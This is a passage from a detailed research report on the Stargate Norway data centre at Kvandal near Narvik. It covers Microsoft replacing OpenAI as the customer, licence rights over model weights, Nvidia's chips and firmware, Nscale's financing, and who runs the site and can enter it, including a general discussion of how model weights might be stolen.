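Journalists disagreed about how firm OpenAI's plan to rent capacity was. Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* reported that OpenAI "will now lease the capacity through Microsoft". Mobile Europe's *OpenAI pulls out of Norway deal with Microsoft as substitute* said only that OpenAI "might" rent some of it later. Knobloch's *Microsoft takes over OpenAI data center in Norway* reported that a spokesperson had told Bloomberg that OpenAI was still examining an agreement on capacity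 in Norway.

The cautious versions fit OpenAI's words better. "We will work with them" states an intention without specifying how much capacity OpenAI wants, when, or whether Microsoft has agreed to provide it at this site.

### Norwegian reports that still named OpenAI

On 2 September 2026, nearly five months after the Microsoft expansion, Fenstad described Kvandal in the Norwegian technology publication Digi.no as a data centre where OpenAI is the customer. According to a photo caption in the same article, Nscale, OpenAI and Aker were building the site together.

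This is most likely outdated background. Fenstad was reporting on Hent's building contract, based on a stock exchange notice from Hent's owner, Sentia. Fenstad cites no separate source for the remark about OpenAI, and the caption matches the July 2025 plan, not the September 2026 arrangements.

Digi.no's other coverage also points to Microsoft. *Microsoft trekker seg ut av stor Nscale-avtale* (Røise, 2026) linked to Digi.no's April report about Microsoft putting new billions into Narvik. In November, a caption in *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* (Seglsten, 2026) described the Narvik site as a collaboration with Microsoft and others.

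Nscale's filing for its stock market listing is better evidence than any of these background remarks. Rijo's summary of the September version named Microsoft and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as the large customers. Their contracts are together worth up to $88.4 billion, or about 85% of Nscale's total. The remaining 15% could include a small contract with OpenAI. But a contract for half of Narvik would have been about as large as Microsoft's first one, and it would be odd for Nscale and OpenAI not to disclose it after announcing the project so publicly.

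Anthropic's contracts with Nscale are for capacity in West Virginia, not Norway. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is a customer in Norway, but at Glomfjord rather than Narvik.

### How OpenAI's models could run at Kvandal anyway

OpenAI's models can run on machines that Microsoft rents from Nscale without any contract between OpenAI and Nscale. This could happen in two ways.

In the first, OpenAI is Microsoft's customer. It orders capacity from Azure, Microsoft assigns it machines at Kvandal, and OpenAI loads its own weights onto them. OpenAI has a contract with Microsoft, and Microsoft has a separate one with Nscale. If something went wrong in the halls, OpenAI would normally have to take it up with Microsoft, which would take it up with Nscale. Any security requirement OpenAI wanted the staff at Kvandal to follow would have to be in both contracts.

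In the second, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models itself to serve its own customers. Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after artificial general intelligence (AGI), with what Microsoft called "appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI would not need to order anything, and it might not know which building its model was running in.

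#### Does the licence cover the weights?

The October 2025 terms indicate that it does. According to the company's summary of them, Microsoft's rights to "research IP", the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models, were to end in 2030, or earlier if an expert panel verified that OpenAI had reached AGI. The summary excludes model weights, model architecture and inference code (the software that runs a trained model) from research IP and states that Microsoft retains its rights to them.

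Models that OpenAI makes only for internal use or research are an exception. They count as research IP, so Microsoft's rights to them were to expire sooner. A model that OpenAI kept to itself would therefore be less likely to reach Kvandal through the licence than one it had released, at least in the early 2030s.

OpenAI (2026) announced amended terms on 27 April, less than two weeks after the Narvik expansion. These are the most recent ones the companies have published:

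- Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can license the same technology to others, which does not reduce what Microsoft itself may do with it.
- Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner. New OpenAI products appear first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot, and chooses not to, support what they need.
- OpenAI can offer all its products through any cloud provider. Under the October terms, it could offer its API products (the ones that let developers build OpenAI's models into their own software) only through Azure.

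The short April announcement does not discuss weights separately. The provision on weights probably survives, since a cloud company has little use for a licence to a model it can't run, but the full contract is not public. It is also unknown whether Microsoft may put the weights in any building it chooses. OpenAI would have good reason to ask for limits on sites that another company operates, such as Kvandal, and Microsoft might have agreed to them.

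#### Other models

Microsoft may use the site for something other than OpenAI's models. The October terms allow it to pursue AGI alone or with third parties, so it could run its own models at Kvandal, and its cloud customers could run theirs. When Microsoft signed the first contract, Jon Tinter, one of its executives, talked about delivering "our latest and most advanced AI services" to customers in Norway and across Europe. That sounds more like answering users' requests than training new models, although the same chips can do both.

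### Are any model weights at Kvandal yet?

OpenAI probably never became a customer of Stargate Norway. Microsoft, OpenAI and Nscale have not named any model that runs or will run there, and no news report has either. The site also appears to be unfinished, and the first data centre will probably not be ready until 2027.

Nscale's financial figures are consistent with this. The value of its active contracts across all its sites rose from $2.6 billion at the end of August 2026 to about $6.4 billion in mid-November, according to EconoTimes and Dina. That $3.8 billion increase is smaller than Microsoft's first Narvik contract, so that contract can't have become fully active during that time. A first batch of chips could still have gone into service without an announcement.

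Once the site is running, from 2027 onwards, the lack of an announcement will be poor evidence that no frontier model is there. Cloud companies seldom disclose which buildings hold which models, partly for security reasons, and Microsoft can move a model between sites by copying its weights.

### The promised access for Norwegian and European users

According to the July 2025 announcement, Aker and Nscale would "work to provide priority access to Norway's AI ecosystem", which OpenAI described as start-ups and scientific researchers. They would also offer surplus capacity to public and private users in the UK, the Nordic countries and Northern Europe.

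These promises were loose from the start. OpenAI did not specify an amount of capacity, a price or a date, and "work to provide" commits the partners only to trying. Surplus capacity is whatever the main customers don't use.

OpenAI's withdrawal did not cancel the promises, because Aker and Nscale were supposed to keep them. But Aker has also left the joint venture, so only Nscale can still do so, and it has neither confirmed nor withdrawn the plan. When the partners announced Microsoft's first contract, Aker's chief executive, Øyvind Eriksen, called Narvik a launchpad for "Europe's sovereign cloud", but the announcement did not reserve any capacity for local users. Nscale's April 2026 release doesn't mention priority access or surplus capacity. In that release, Tinter spoke of making sure that "Microsoft customers" have the infrastructure they need.

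The change of customer has probably left little capacity to share. If Microsoft has most of the 230 MW, Nscale would have to serve Norwegian researchers from the rest or from the 290 MW expansion, for which it does not yet have grid capacity. Norwegian start-ups will be able to rent from Azure, but they would pay Microsoft's prices and have no priority over other customers, and their work might not run in Narvik.

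### Has anything changed since Microsoft left Loughton?

There is no sign that the Narvik contract has changed. In October 2026 the British newspaper The Telegraph reported that Microsoft had ended its agreement to rent capacity at Loughton, where the grid could not supply enough power until the 2030s. An Nscale spokesperson told the paper that the problem did not affect its other contracts with Microsoft. Wheatley wrote that the other projects Nscale had announced alongside Loughton, including one in Norway, were believed to be on track.

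The cause of the Loughton cancellation does not apply at Kvandal, where Statnett has already reserved 230 MW. Delays could still become a problem. Microsoft's first contract called for deliveries from 2026, but the site has slipped into 2027, apparently with Microsoft's agreement. It is not known what Microsoft could do if Nscale missed the new dates. Nscale's contract with Anthropic gives some idea, since Anthropic can terminate part of it if Nscale misses a stated deadline.

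Microsoft has become more cautious about Nscale elsewhere. On 5 November, Seglsten reported, citing the Financial Times, that Microsoft had turned down an option worth tens of billions of dollars to more than double its contract at Nscale's Texas site. Microsoft did not cancel its existing order there.

Aker's chief executive played down the loss of Loughton as a "minor contract", according to Tech.eu's *Microsoft "minor contract" loss, says Nscale key investor* (2026). As Nscale's largest shareholder, Aker had an obvious interest in reassuring investors before the listing, but the amended prospectus of 12 November gives the claim some support. Nscale reported $105.8 billion of active and signed contracts, up from $103.4 billion at the end of August. New contracts could have offset a loss in that total, and the figure does not show Narvik separately. Still, Nscale would almost certainly have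 had to tell investors if its largest customer in Norway had left.

Microsoft's decision in Texas matters more for the next stage at Kvandal than for the current one. Nscale wants to add 290 MW, and it has less reason than in April to assume that Microsoft will rent that capacity.

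## Who owns the Nvidia chips, and what control does Nvidia keep?

Nscale very probably buys and owns the Nvidia chips for Kvandal, and Microsoft rents them. Nvidia gives up ownership when it sells a chip, but it is still Nscale's main supplier and one of its investors, and it writes software the chips need to run. These roles give Nvidia a lot of influence over Nscale's business, but not a login to the servers or a way to read the weights on them. In principle Nvidia could write an update that steals weights, but somebody else would have to install it.

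Nscale may not own many of the chips yet. Epoch AI saw no working building in July 2026, and Nscale plans to deliver the newest generation in 2027.

### From Nvidia to the data hall

Nvidia designs its chips and pays other companies to manufacture them. It sells them to server makers such as Dell and Lenovo, which build them into racks and sell the racks to cloud companies. The current large rack is the NVL72, which is liquid-cooled and holds 72 GPUs in 18 trays of four. The GPUs are wired together so closely that a program can treat them almost as one processor.

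Epoch AI lists the chip owner at Narvik as "Nscale (likely)" and the user as "Microsoft (likely)". The wording of the deals supports both labels. Aker described Microsoft's first contract as securing "access" to computing capacity, which suggests that Microsoft doesn't own the machines. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft "will rent" the chips in the April 2026 order, and the price of the first contract is far too high to cover only space and electricity. Microsoft made the same kind of deal with another neocloud, IREN, in November 2025. Under that five-year contract, IREN agreed to buy the GPUs from Dell.

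Nscale has not published a purchase order or said which of its subsidiaries holds the chips. The holder may be Aker Narvik GPU DA, one of the entities that Aker and Nscale planned in 2025. Alternatively, a leasing company could own the chips and rent them to Nscale, as happens at some other AI data centres.

No public source mentions Microsoft supplying its own hardware, though it could do so on a small scale. Microsoft uses network and security cards of its own design in its data centres, and it might want some at Narvik. Such a card can keep encryption keys out of reach of the people who maintain the server.

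#### Who builds and repairs the racks?

Dell is the best guess for the supplier of the first order. When Nscale announced in October 2025 that it would supply Microsoft with about 200,000 GPUs in four countries, it described the work as "in collaboration with Dell Technologies". The GPU counts for the sites in that release add up to roughly 200,000 only if they include the 52,000 for Narvik. Dell's *Powering AI Infrastructure* describes how Dell supplies Nscale with servers and Nvidia network switches, assembles them into racks and provides support afterwards, but it covers the partnership in general and is not evidence about Narvik in particular.

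Nscale also works with Dell's competitors. In Iceland, Lenovo and the IT company Computacenter helped it install 64 liquid-cooled racks of GB300 GPUs, according to Tech & Business. Dell and Lenovo both invested in the funding round Nscale (2026) announced in March, so neither has an obvious advantage as an investor. The builder of the newer racks for Narvik is unknown.

The company that builds a rack usually repairs it under warranty, either by sending technicians or by shipping parts to the operator. Returning a failed GPU doesn't expose model weights, because its memory is erased when it loses power, but a storage drive keeps its contents. Operators with sensitive customers therefore often destroy failed drives instead of returning them.

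### From 100,000 GPUs to two Microsoft orders

The number and generation of GPUs have both changed. The table's first row is a target the partners set before they had a customer, and the other two rows are Microsoft orders. The last column assumes 72 GPUs per rack.

| Announced | GPUs | Generation | Delivery | Racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 100,000 | Not specified | By the end of 2026 | About 1,389 |
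| September and October 2025 | About 52,000 | GB300 (Blackwell) | In stages from 2026 | About 722 |
| April 2026 | More than 30,000 | Rubin | 2027 | About 417 |

Nscale still gave its target as 100,000 GPUs when it announced its Series B funding round, after Microsoft had signed its first contract. In March 2026, Nscale (2026) announced that it would bring more than 100,000 GPUs to Europe, beginning in 2027. That figure covers all of Nscale's European sites, so it does not confirm the original plan for Narvik.

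At 8-bit arithmetic, a GB300 is roughly as fast as two and a half H100s, and a Rubin GPU is as fast as nearly nine. By that measure, the 30,000 Rubin GPUs alone would match a little over 100,000 GB300s.

It is doubtful whether the site has enough power for both Microsoft orders in full. Narvik's 52,000 GB300s would need about 113 MW at the power per chip planned for Loughton, or 120 MW at the rate of Nscale's Texas campus, where 104,000 GB300s share about 240 MW. Epoch AI's estimate of 92 MW of IT power appears to describe the Rubin order, which would need about 120 MW with cooling. Even if the GB300 figures already include cooling, the two orders would need 233 to 240 MW together, slightly more than the 230 MW that Statnett has reserved. These estimates are rough, so both orders might just fit without Microsoft giving up any GB300s. In March, Nscale still said that both generations would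 reach customers in 2027, though it did not say at which sites.

#### Why did the date slip?

Nscale's explanation, as National Technology News reported it, is that it and Microsoft chose to wait for the Rubin chips.

The reason is plausible, because electricity limits how much computing the site can do. NVIDIA advertises up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt from a Rubin rack as from a rack of GB200s, the chips that preceded the GB300. (A token is a unit of text that a language model reads or writes, usually a short word or part of one.) Ten times is the best case, and the gain over the GB300s that Microsoft had ordered would be smaller. But even a threefold gain would be worth waiting a few months for at a site that can't easily get more power.

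The switch to Rubin chips is probably not the whole reason for the delay. Hent signed the contract for the second and third buildings only in September 2026, so those buildings would have been late for a 2026 opening whichever chips Nscale had chosen. The Rubin order also doesn't explain why no GB300s were running by July 2026, unless Microsoft had agreed to give them up or wait for them. Nscale may have used a construction delay to install better chips, in which case its account would be true but incomplete.

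### One rack can hold a whole model

A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes (GB) of fast memory attached to it, so a full rack has

72 × 288 GB = 20,736 GB, or about 20.7 terabytes (TB).

The space a model needs depends on how many parameters (weights) it has and how precisely each is stored:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

The leading American companies do not publish the size of their models, but some Chinese developers do. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about one trillion parameters. At 8 bits each, they take up 1 TB, or about a twentieth of a rack's memory. A model ten times as large would need 10 TB, still less than half. The rack must also hold the working data of the conversations it is handling, which can take up considerable memory. Even so, one Rubin rack can very probably hold a complete frontier model and serve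 users with it. So can a GB300 rack, because it also has 288 GB of memory per GPU.

Microsoft's Rubin order could therefore hold hundreds of complete copies of the same model. Operators sometimes spread one model over several racks for speed, but they don't have to, so administrative control of a single rack could be enough to steal the model. The stolen file would fit on one or a few storage drives.

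The count of 417 racks assumes that Nscale counts each Rubin package as one GPU. Each package contains two large pieces of silicon, which Nvidia at one stage planned to count separately. If Nscale counted them that way, the order would fill only about 208 racks. Epoch AI's projection of 5.25 × 10²⁰ operations a second supports the higher number, because it works out to 1.75 × 10¹⁶ for each of 30,000 GPUs, which matches the 8-bit speed Nvidia gives for a whole package.

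### The $1.4 billion loan against GPUs

On 12 February 2026, Nscale (2026) announced a $1.4 billion "delayed draw term loan" backed by GPUs. With such a loan, the lenders commit the full sum at the start and the borrower takes it in instalments, typically as equipment arrives. Funds managed by the investment firms PIMCO, Blue Owl and LuminArx led the lending.

Chips are unusual collateral because they lose value quickly. A building will probably still be worth something in twenty years, but a five-year-old GPU may sell for a small fraction of its original price. Lenders therefore usually lend less than the chips cost, require repayment within a few years, and take rights over the customer's rental payments. Nscale wrote that the loan would pay for "a portion" of its purchases, which is consistent with lending less than the full cost. The customer contract is often better security than the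 chips, since Microsoft's payments are more predictable than the resale price of used GPUs.

Nscale would still own chips it had pledged in this way, and the pledge would not give the lenders a password or a right to look at customers' data. The lenders could normally take or sell the chips only after a default.

#### Does the loan cover Narvik's chips?

The money may cover some of the Nvidia chips at Narvik. It is for clusters in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and the UK, but the announcement does not name Narvik. Most of it is meant for customers with signed contracts, and as of February the largest contract Nscale had announced in those four countries was for Narvik. Nscale's chief executive, Josh Payne, also mentioned "large-scale hubs in Norway" in the announcement.

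On the other hand, Nscale has a second Norwegian site at Glomfjord, and in February it still owned only half of the Narvik joint venture. The lenders might not have wanted chips that another company partly owned. The Rubin order came two months later, so it can't have been among the signed contracts. However, Nscale could also use part of the loan for "pipeline clusters", meaning future projects.

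The loan is also too small to pay for everything at Narvik. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the first 92 MW at $3.5 billion. The buildings account for around $700 million of that, at the rate implied by Nscale's separate building loan, which leaves about $2.8 billion, mostly for chips and networking. The GPU loan would cover only half of this remainder, even if Nscale spent none of it in the other three countries. Nscale's total debt was only $137.4 million at the end of June, so it had drawn less than a tenth of the loan by then.

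The GPU loan has different lenders from the $790 million that Nscale raised in May for the Narvik data centre, so one group of creditors may have a claim on the chips and another on the halls that house them.

### Nvidia as supplier and investor

Nvidia's strongest hold on Nscale is its control over the supply of chips it has not yet delivered. Nscale's filing for its stock market listing lists its heavy dependence on Nvidia for GPUs as a risk to investors (杨, 2026, *AI数据中心公司Nscale公开递交美股IPO申请，英伟达持股超5%*). Dina reported that Nvidia has no obligation to give Nscale "priority allocation, favorable pricing or early access to new products". If Nvidia sent the next batch of Rubin GPUs to another customer, Nscale could miss its delivery dates to Microsoft, even if Nvidia did nothing to the equipment at Kvandal.

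Nvidia also influences how companies build such sites through its DSX blueprint, a standard design for AI data centres that includes a computer simulation of the building. Nvidia named Nscale as one of the blueprint's contributors (NVIDIA, 2026). A builder who follows the blueprint will choose cooling and power equipment that suits Nvidia's racks. This makes it harder to switch to another chip designer later, but it doesn't give Nvidia a role in running the building.

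Nvidia owns more than 5% of Nscale in non-voting shares. It got the stake through warrants (rights to buy shares on agreed terms) that Nscale issued in its Series B round. The shares rise and fall in value like any others, but Nvidia can't use them to elect directors or vote on resolutions. Aker, by contrast, can probably vote its whole stake.

Nvidia is putting in more money through the convertible financing that Nscale agreed in September 2026. *Nscale closed a $3.36B pre-IPO round led by Third Point* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that $1 billion from Nvidia was still to come. According to 杨, Nscale would give Nvidia convertible notes or non-voting shares for that money, with completion due on 16 November. The amended prospectus raised Nvidia's total commitment to $2 billion. If the round is still $3.36 billion, Nvidia is supplying about 60% of it.

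The notes are unsecured, so they don't give Nvidia a claim on particular chips or buildings. If Nscale failed, lenders with collateral would be repaid before Nvidia. Nvidia also gets no extra votes for the additional money as long as it holds notes or non-voting shares.

Nscale needs both chips and cash from Nvidia, so it will listen to what Nvidia wants. Dina cited a report in The Information that deals at Nscale depended on Nvidia continuing to invest at its recent pace. Nvidia could use this dependence to argue for a particular product or delivery schedule. Asking Nscale to hand over a customer's weights would be very different, because doing so would presumably breach Nscale's contract with Microsoft and endanger most of its business in Norway. Nscale's staff might not have access to the weights anyway.

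### What Nvidia's firmware and drivers allow

Nvidia also writes the software closest to the chips. Firmware runs on the GPU itself and manages basic functions such as startup, memory and power. The driver runs on the server and lets the operating system use the GPU. Nvidia has published the source code of part of its Linux driver since 2022, but it does not publish the firmware's source code.

Nvidia signs its firmware with a secret cryptographic key. When a GPU starts, its hardware checks the signature and will not run firmware without a valid one. This protects the owner, because an intruder can't simply replace the firmware with a malicious version. It also means Nscale and Microsoft can't run their own version and have to trust Nvidia about what its firmware does.

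Nvidia has used this position to restrict its products before. In 2021 it sold a gaming card, the GeForce RTX 3060, with a limit that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The driver and the card's firmware together enforced the limit. Nvidia then released a test driver that mistakenly removed it. The episode shows that Nvidia can use software to discourage one particular use of a chip, although it announced this limit before buyers paid.

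The signing key does not give Nvidia a remote connection to the chips, however. New firmware reaches a GPU in Narvik only if an administrator downloads and installs it. Data centre operators usually test updates first, and some keep an old version for a long time. If Nvidia fell out with Nscale, the installed firmware would keep working, but Nvidia could stop providing security fixes, technical help and spare parts. That would make the machines less secure and less reliable over months or years. Some of Nvidia's paid software checks for a valid licence, including a product that divides a GPU among several virtual machines, but a customer who rents whole machines doesn't need that product.

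#### Fleet and location software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software for monitoring large numbers of GPUs. The customer installs a small program that sends data such as temperature, power use, errors and software versions from its servers to a dashboard that Nvidia hosts. Nvidia described the data as read-only, meaning the service can't change a GPU's settings. An operator could use the dashboard to find a rack that is overheating or running outdated firmware.

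Reuters reported the same month that Nvidia had also developed a way to estimate which country a chip is in, partly from how long the chip takes to respond to Nvidia's servers. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server, because the signal has to go there and back. This method could expose a rack smuggled from Norway to another continent, but it could not show who was near the rack or which model it was running.

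Neither function helps Nvidia if the customer does not install the software or blocks its internet access. Nscale and Microsoft have not said whether they will use the software at Kvandal. If they do, Nvidia could learn how busy the chips are, which might be commercially sensitive, but it would not receive the weights.

#### Does Nvidia have a kill switch?

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's GPUs do not and should not have kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, or backdoors, which would let someone secretly bypass its security. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. The regulator did not publish evidence for the allegation. At the time, some American politicians also wanted chips to report their location.

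The denial is probably true. Security researchers study these chips closely, and the discovery of a hidden switch would badly hurt Nvidia by giving foreign customers a strong reason to buy elsewhere. But outsiders can't fully confirm the denial without the firmware's source code and the details of the hardware. The denial also covers only what the chips contain now. Nvidia could presumably write new firmware that disabled a GPU, and the GPU would accept it because Nvidia had signed it.

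### Could Nvidia reach the weights?

Supplying the chips does not by itself give Nvidia control over the weights. To steal them remotely, Nvidia would have to write and sign a malicious driver or firmware update, and an administrator at Nscale or Microsoft would have to install it. The code would then have to find the weights in memory and send something like a terabyte of data out through a network that Nvidia doesn't run. A careful administrator could stop the theft by delaying the update or by limiting how much data can leave the servers.

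The attack is still possible in principle, and confidential computing would not rule it out, because Nvidia's own firmware helps to enforce that protection. It could also happen without Nvidia's consent. In 2022 hackers stole two of Nvidia's certificates for signing Windows software, and criminals soon used them to make malware look like genuine Nvidia drivers. Those certificates could not sign GPU firmware, but a thief who obtained the firmware key could try to pass off malicious firmware as Nvidia's in a data centre.

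Microsoft and OpenAI rely on Nvidia's firmware wherever they use its GPUs, including in buildings Microsoft owns, so the risk is not specific to Narvik.

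## Who runs the site day to day, and who can enter the halls?

Nscale probably has most of the physical control at Kvandal. It owns 51% of Nordscale Operations, the company that is to manage the facilities, and it is hiring its own engineers to look after the servers. Nordkraft owns the other 49% of Nordscale, so it probably has some say in how the buildings are run. Microsoft, the customer, can restrict who gets near the machines only as far as its unpublished contract with Nscale allows.

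For now, most of the people who enter the site are builders. Norwegian rules require a construction client to keep a daily list of everyone working on the site, and workers must carry identity cards. Nscale wrote in *HSE Manager*, an advertisement for a health and safety manager at Narvik, that outside firms were handling several safety functions. Hent plans to finish in 2027, according to Fenstad. If the first hall opens before the others are ready, builders will be working next to live servers. Security matters during construction because a listening device hidden behind a wall panel then could stay there for years.

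### From Nscale alone to Nordscale

Under the July 2025 plan, Nscale was to design and build the site. The launch release did not name an operator. Global Construction Review's *OpenAI, Nscale and Aker to build massive ‘Stargate’ datacentre in Norway* reported that Nscale would also lead operations. That was a reasonable guess, since Nscale sells everything from the building to the cloud software.

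The joint venture then put together a management team. By November 2025, Petter Tømmeraas was Aker Nscale's director of data centre services (Eidum, 2025, *UiT and Aker Nscale to collaborate on major AI initiative*). A photo caption in Nordkraft's October release gives his company as Aker, so some of the operating experience may have come from Aker. After Aker left, Nscale described the project as solely managed by Nscale, which Blackridge Research took to mean that Nscale was directly responsible for operations. Twelve weeks later, Nscale brought in a partner to help run the site.

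Nscale and Nordkraft announced Nordscale Operations AS on 6 July 2026. It was due to begin operations before the end of the year, with its main office on the site. According to Nscale's press release, Nordscale was recruiting for mechanical, personnel, health and safety, and other roles. It also planned to use local and national suppliers for catering, cleaning, logistics, landscaping, snow removal, maintenance and specialist technical services. The Energy Mag's *Nscale, Nordkraft Form Venture to Run Narvik AI Data Center* (2026) noted that the owners did not disclose the financial terms or how many people Nordscale would employ.

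In their announcement, Nscale and Nordkraft described Nordscale's job in two ways, and did not mention servers, networks, customers' systems or guards. In the main text, Nordscale will "manage data center facilities", which in this industry usually means the building and its power, cooling and fire protection. In the fact box, it will manage "Nscale's AI data center", which could include the computers. The narrower reading fits better with the jobs and suppliers in the announcement and with Nscale's own recruitment in Narvik.

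#### What 51% gives Nscale

Under Norwegian company law, a simple majority of votes normally elects a company's board, and the board appoints the chief executive. Changing the articles of association takes two-thirds. With 51%, Nscale can therefore choose Nordscale's directors but can't rewrite its articles without Nordkraft, unless the owners have agreed otherwise. They probably have, because a partner with 49% would normally insist on some board seats and a veto over matters such as the budget.

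The Norwegian company register lists the directors of every limited company, so Nordscale's entry would show who sits on its board, but not any private shareholders' agreement. Nordscale's contract with the company that owns the halls probably matters more for physical control, because it should specify what Nordscale's staff may do there and how Nscale can replace Nordscale as operator. That contract is not public either.

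### Nordkraft's two roles

Nordkraft is a power company owned mostly by public bodies. The table shows its owners in October 2025, according to Nordkraft, and the indirect share of Nordscale each would have through Nordkraft's 49% stake.

| Owner | Share of Nordkraft | Indirect share of Nordscale |
|---|---|---|
| Hålogaland Kraft Holding | 37.62% | 18.4% |
| Narvik municipality | 35.60% | 17.4% |
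| Jämtkraft AB (Sweden) | 19.93% | 9.8% |
| Trollfjord AS | 4.40% | 2.2% |
| Andøy Energi Holding AS | 2.45% | 1.2% |

None of these owners controls Nordkraft alone. Narvik municipality lost its small indirect interest in the site companies when Nordkraft sold its shares in them in 2025, but it now has an indirect interest in the operator. The municipality is also the planning authority. Digi.no's *Ja til sjøvannskjøling av datasenter i Bjerkvik* reported that Narvik's politicians have agreed to a study of the seawater cooling plant, on condition that Nscale documents how the warmer water would affect marine life. Nscale must also replace a local play area, Eventyrskogen ("the fairytale forest"), if the work affects it.

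Nordkraft was already hiring out resources to the construction project when it sold its shares in the site companies, and it regularly operates infrastructure for other companies. The plants it runs produce more than 2.6 terawatt-hours of renewable power a year, more than half of it at plants it runs for others around Norway.

Nordkraft also owns and operates the regional grid, which has about 52,000 customers, and its subsidiary Nordkraft Industrinett built the Skoglund substation that feeds the data centre. At its full 230 MW, the data centre would be enormous by local standards:

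230 MW × 8,760 hours = about 2.0 TWh a year.

This is more than Nordkraft generates in its own plants.

Having one group on both sides of the connection has practical advantages. For example, Nordkraft Industrinett can arrange the date of a cable shutdown for maintenance with people its parent company knows well. But it also creates a conflict of interest. After a power failure, who pays can depend on whether the fault was in the grid or in the data centre's own equipment. Nordkraft has a stake in both answers, so Nscale and Microsoft would want to keep their own measurements. Norwegian energy law reduces the problem by requiring grid companies to be legally separate from their group's other businesses and to treat customers neutrally.

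One group may employ or direct people who know both the incoming power supply and the inside of the buildings, which is a security risk. A saboteur who recruited the right person at Nordkraft might be able to cause an outage without help from anyone at Nscale. Stealing model weights, however, would require access to the servers or their software.

### An ordinary day and an ordinary fault

Nscale and Nordkraft have publicly described only some of the daily work at Kvandal. The table separates their descriptions from what other data centres usually do.

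| Task | Who probably does it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Watching power and cooling | Nordscale, Nscale's engineers or both | Documented at Kvandal, but the division of work is unknown |
| Cleaning and snow removal | Nordscale's suppliers | Documented at Kvandal as a plan |
| Replacing a failed server tray | Nscale's engineers, perhaps with the rack maker | Nscale's role partly documented at Kvandal; the rack maker's is standard practice elsewhere |
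| Guarding doors and checking visitors | A security firm managed by Nscale | Practice at Glomfjord; unknown at Kvandal |
| Escorting a contractor | Guards or Nscale's staff | Standard practice elsewhere; unknown at Kvandal |
| Wiping or destroying a drive | Nscale or a specialist firm | Standard practice elsewhere; unknown at Kvandal |

#### Power and cooling

A building management system collects readings from the electrical equipment, pumps, fans, leak detectors and fire alarms, and staff watch it around the clock. Operators of large sites allow very little downtime. At Hønefoss in southern Norway, for example, hscale advertised for a facility manager to lead engineers on round-the-clock shifts and keep the site running more than 99.999% of the time. That permits about five minutes of downtime a year, so staff have to be able to reach the equipment at any hour.

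At Kvandal, Nordscale should be doing this work. But on 17 July, eleven days after the Nordscale announcement, a Norwegian government job site was carrying an Nscale advertisement, *Infrastructure Operations Engineers*, for 12 permanent posts in Narvik. The engineers would work shifts on site and "monitor and maintain critical systems like power, cooling, and network connectivity". Nscale may want its own people to check on Nordscale, or it may have reused a general job description. The most natural division would be for Nordscale to maintain the pumps and switchgear and for Nscale's engineers to check that the servers get the power and cooling they need.

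Under the electricity licence, Aker Nscale AS must run the electrical plant itself unless the regulator, NVE, approves another operator. Nordscale could still supply technicians to work under Aker Nscale's direction. If Nordscale is to take over responsibility for the plant, NVE should have an application on file.

The arrangement is simpler at Glomfjord, where Nscale's own subsidiary runs the recruitment for site operations. Nscale's *Facilities Manager* advertised a job there with NScale Drift AS ("drift" is Norwegian for operation), managing power, cooling and security and supervising suppliers. Nscale is also hiring someone to lead a round-the-clock control room at Glomfjord. According to Nscale's *Network Operation Center Manager*, the control room's staff monitor servers, customers' environments and the building management system, including the system that controls the doors. The advertisement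 doesn't mention Kvandal, but staff in one control room can easily monitor several sites. If they also monitored Kvandal, they could see from more than 200 kilometres away when someone opened a door there.

#### A failed server tray

Suppose a GPU stops responding. Monitoring software raises an alarm, and the program that assigns jobs moves the work to other machines. An engineer first tries a restart. If that fails, a technician shuts down the tray that holds the GPU, disconnects it and replaces it with a spare, which someone then tests. The failed tray goes to a repair room or back to its maker.

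Technicians would probably be opening racks every day, because hardware faults are routine at this scale. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 H100 GPUs. It attributed about 78% of them, or about six a day, to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. At the same rate, the 30,000 Rubin GPUs in Microsoft's second order would have about 11 a day. Many of these faults would need only a restart, and Rubin chips may be more or less reliable than H100s.

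Nscale's advertisement asks for expertise in server administration and covers installations and upgrades, which is good evidence that its own staff will do at least some of this work. Norwegian law limits people on continuous shifts to about 36 hours a week, so keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours takes nearly five employees. The 12 engineers could therefore keep only two people on duty at a time, with a little slack for holidays and illness. Nscale will have to hire more people or bring in other companies as the halls fill up.

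The staff at Stargate Norway may report to the manager Nscale sought in its job advertisement *Infrastructure Operations Manager*. That post carries "overall accountability" for every device in a data centre in Norway, and covers spare parts, repairs and contractors. The advertisement does not name the site, so the job could be at Glomfjord instead.

Other Norwegian data centres divide the hardware work in different ways, and a technician may not work for the company that owns the servers. Lefdal Mine Data Centers advertised for technicians to work only for one of its customers. An outside IT company supplies engineers to Green Mountain's site in Rjukan, according to Onitio's *Datacenter Engineer*. Contractors also work at Glomfjord, where CloudBrothers' *Data Center Technician* offered two jobs involving servers and cabling without naming the client.

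Liquid cooling makes it harder to separate work on the building from work on the servers. The partners planned to pipe liquid directly to the chips at Kvandal, so a technician who removes a tray also has to disconnect its coolant hoses. If a connector leaks, both the building's operator and the server team have a reason to be at the rack. Nordscale's mechanics may therefore need to enter the server halls even if they never work on a server.

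#### Contractors and other visitors

Nscale's job advert *Datacenter Security Manager (Glomfjord)* gives the best idea of how the company controls entry. Guards from Securitas, a large Swedish security company, staff the Glomfjord site, and an Nscale manager supervises the contract. The manager also oversees identity checks, visitor records, escorts, cameras, door controls and alarms, and investigates incidents. Nscale advertised a similar job at its North Carolina campuses, so this is probably its usual arrangement.

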